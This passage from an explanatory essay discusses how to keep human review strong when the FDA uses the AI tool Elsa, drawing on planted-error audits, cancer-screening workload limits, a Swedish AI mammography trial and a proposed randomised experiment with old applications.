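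Planted errors keep people alert when real ones are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for tools missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Airports project fake weapons onto some X-ray images of luggage, partly for this reason. In the example above, about a third of the flagged files contain an error, which should be enough to keep reviewers looking. Only one in 172 unflagged files does, so the auditors would need planted errors much more than the reviewers. The agency would also learn from the planted errors how many errors each group misses. It would have to remove every planted error before anyone made a decision based on the file.

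A limit on files per reviewer has a precedent in American cancer screening. After reports in the 1980s that overworked laboratory staff were missing cervical cancers, Congress passed a law in 1988 that led to a limit of 100 slides per person per day. Laboratories must also re-examine at least a tenth of the cases judged normal, including some chosen at random. The rule shows that such limits are workable, but there is less evidence that 100 is the right number. The record of hurried patent examiners does suggest that some limit is needed.

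The best evidence for combining people and AI comes from a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, with about 106,000 women. In one group, AI scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. In the other, two radiologists read every scan. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings and that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.0 in the other.

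That trial is strong evidence that AI does not have to weaken human review. The AI determined how much attention each scan got, but a person still looked at every scan, unlike in the example of flagged files. The radiologists also had an advantage over drug and chemical reviewers, because they answer the same question thousands of times and usually learn from a biopsy or the next screening whether they were right.

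### An experiment with old files

FDA could run a similar trial on old applications, which would put no patients at risk. It could plant serious errors in copies of several hundred INDs and assign them at random to reviewers with and without Elsa, giving both groups the same number of hours. It would need about 300 planted errors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 80 to 70 percent in the share of errors found.

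Afterwards, the reviewers could take comprehension audits like those proposed for AI companies. If reviewers with Elsa found more errors and could explain their decisions just as well, much of the case against AI-assisted review would no longer hold. If they found fewer errors, the FDA should restrict the tool to clerical work until it improved.

The results would be hardest to act on if reviewers using Elsa found more errors but understood the files less well. Patients would be safer in the short run, but the agency would depend on the AI to find errors, and its staff would be less able to tell when the AI had stopped finding them.
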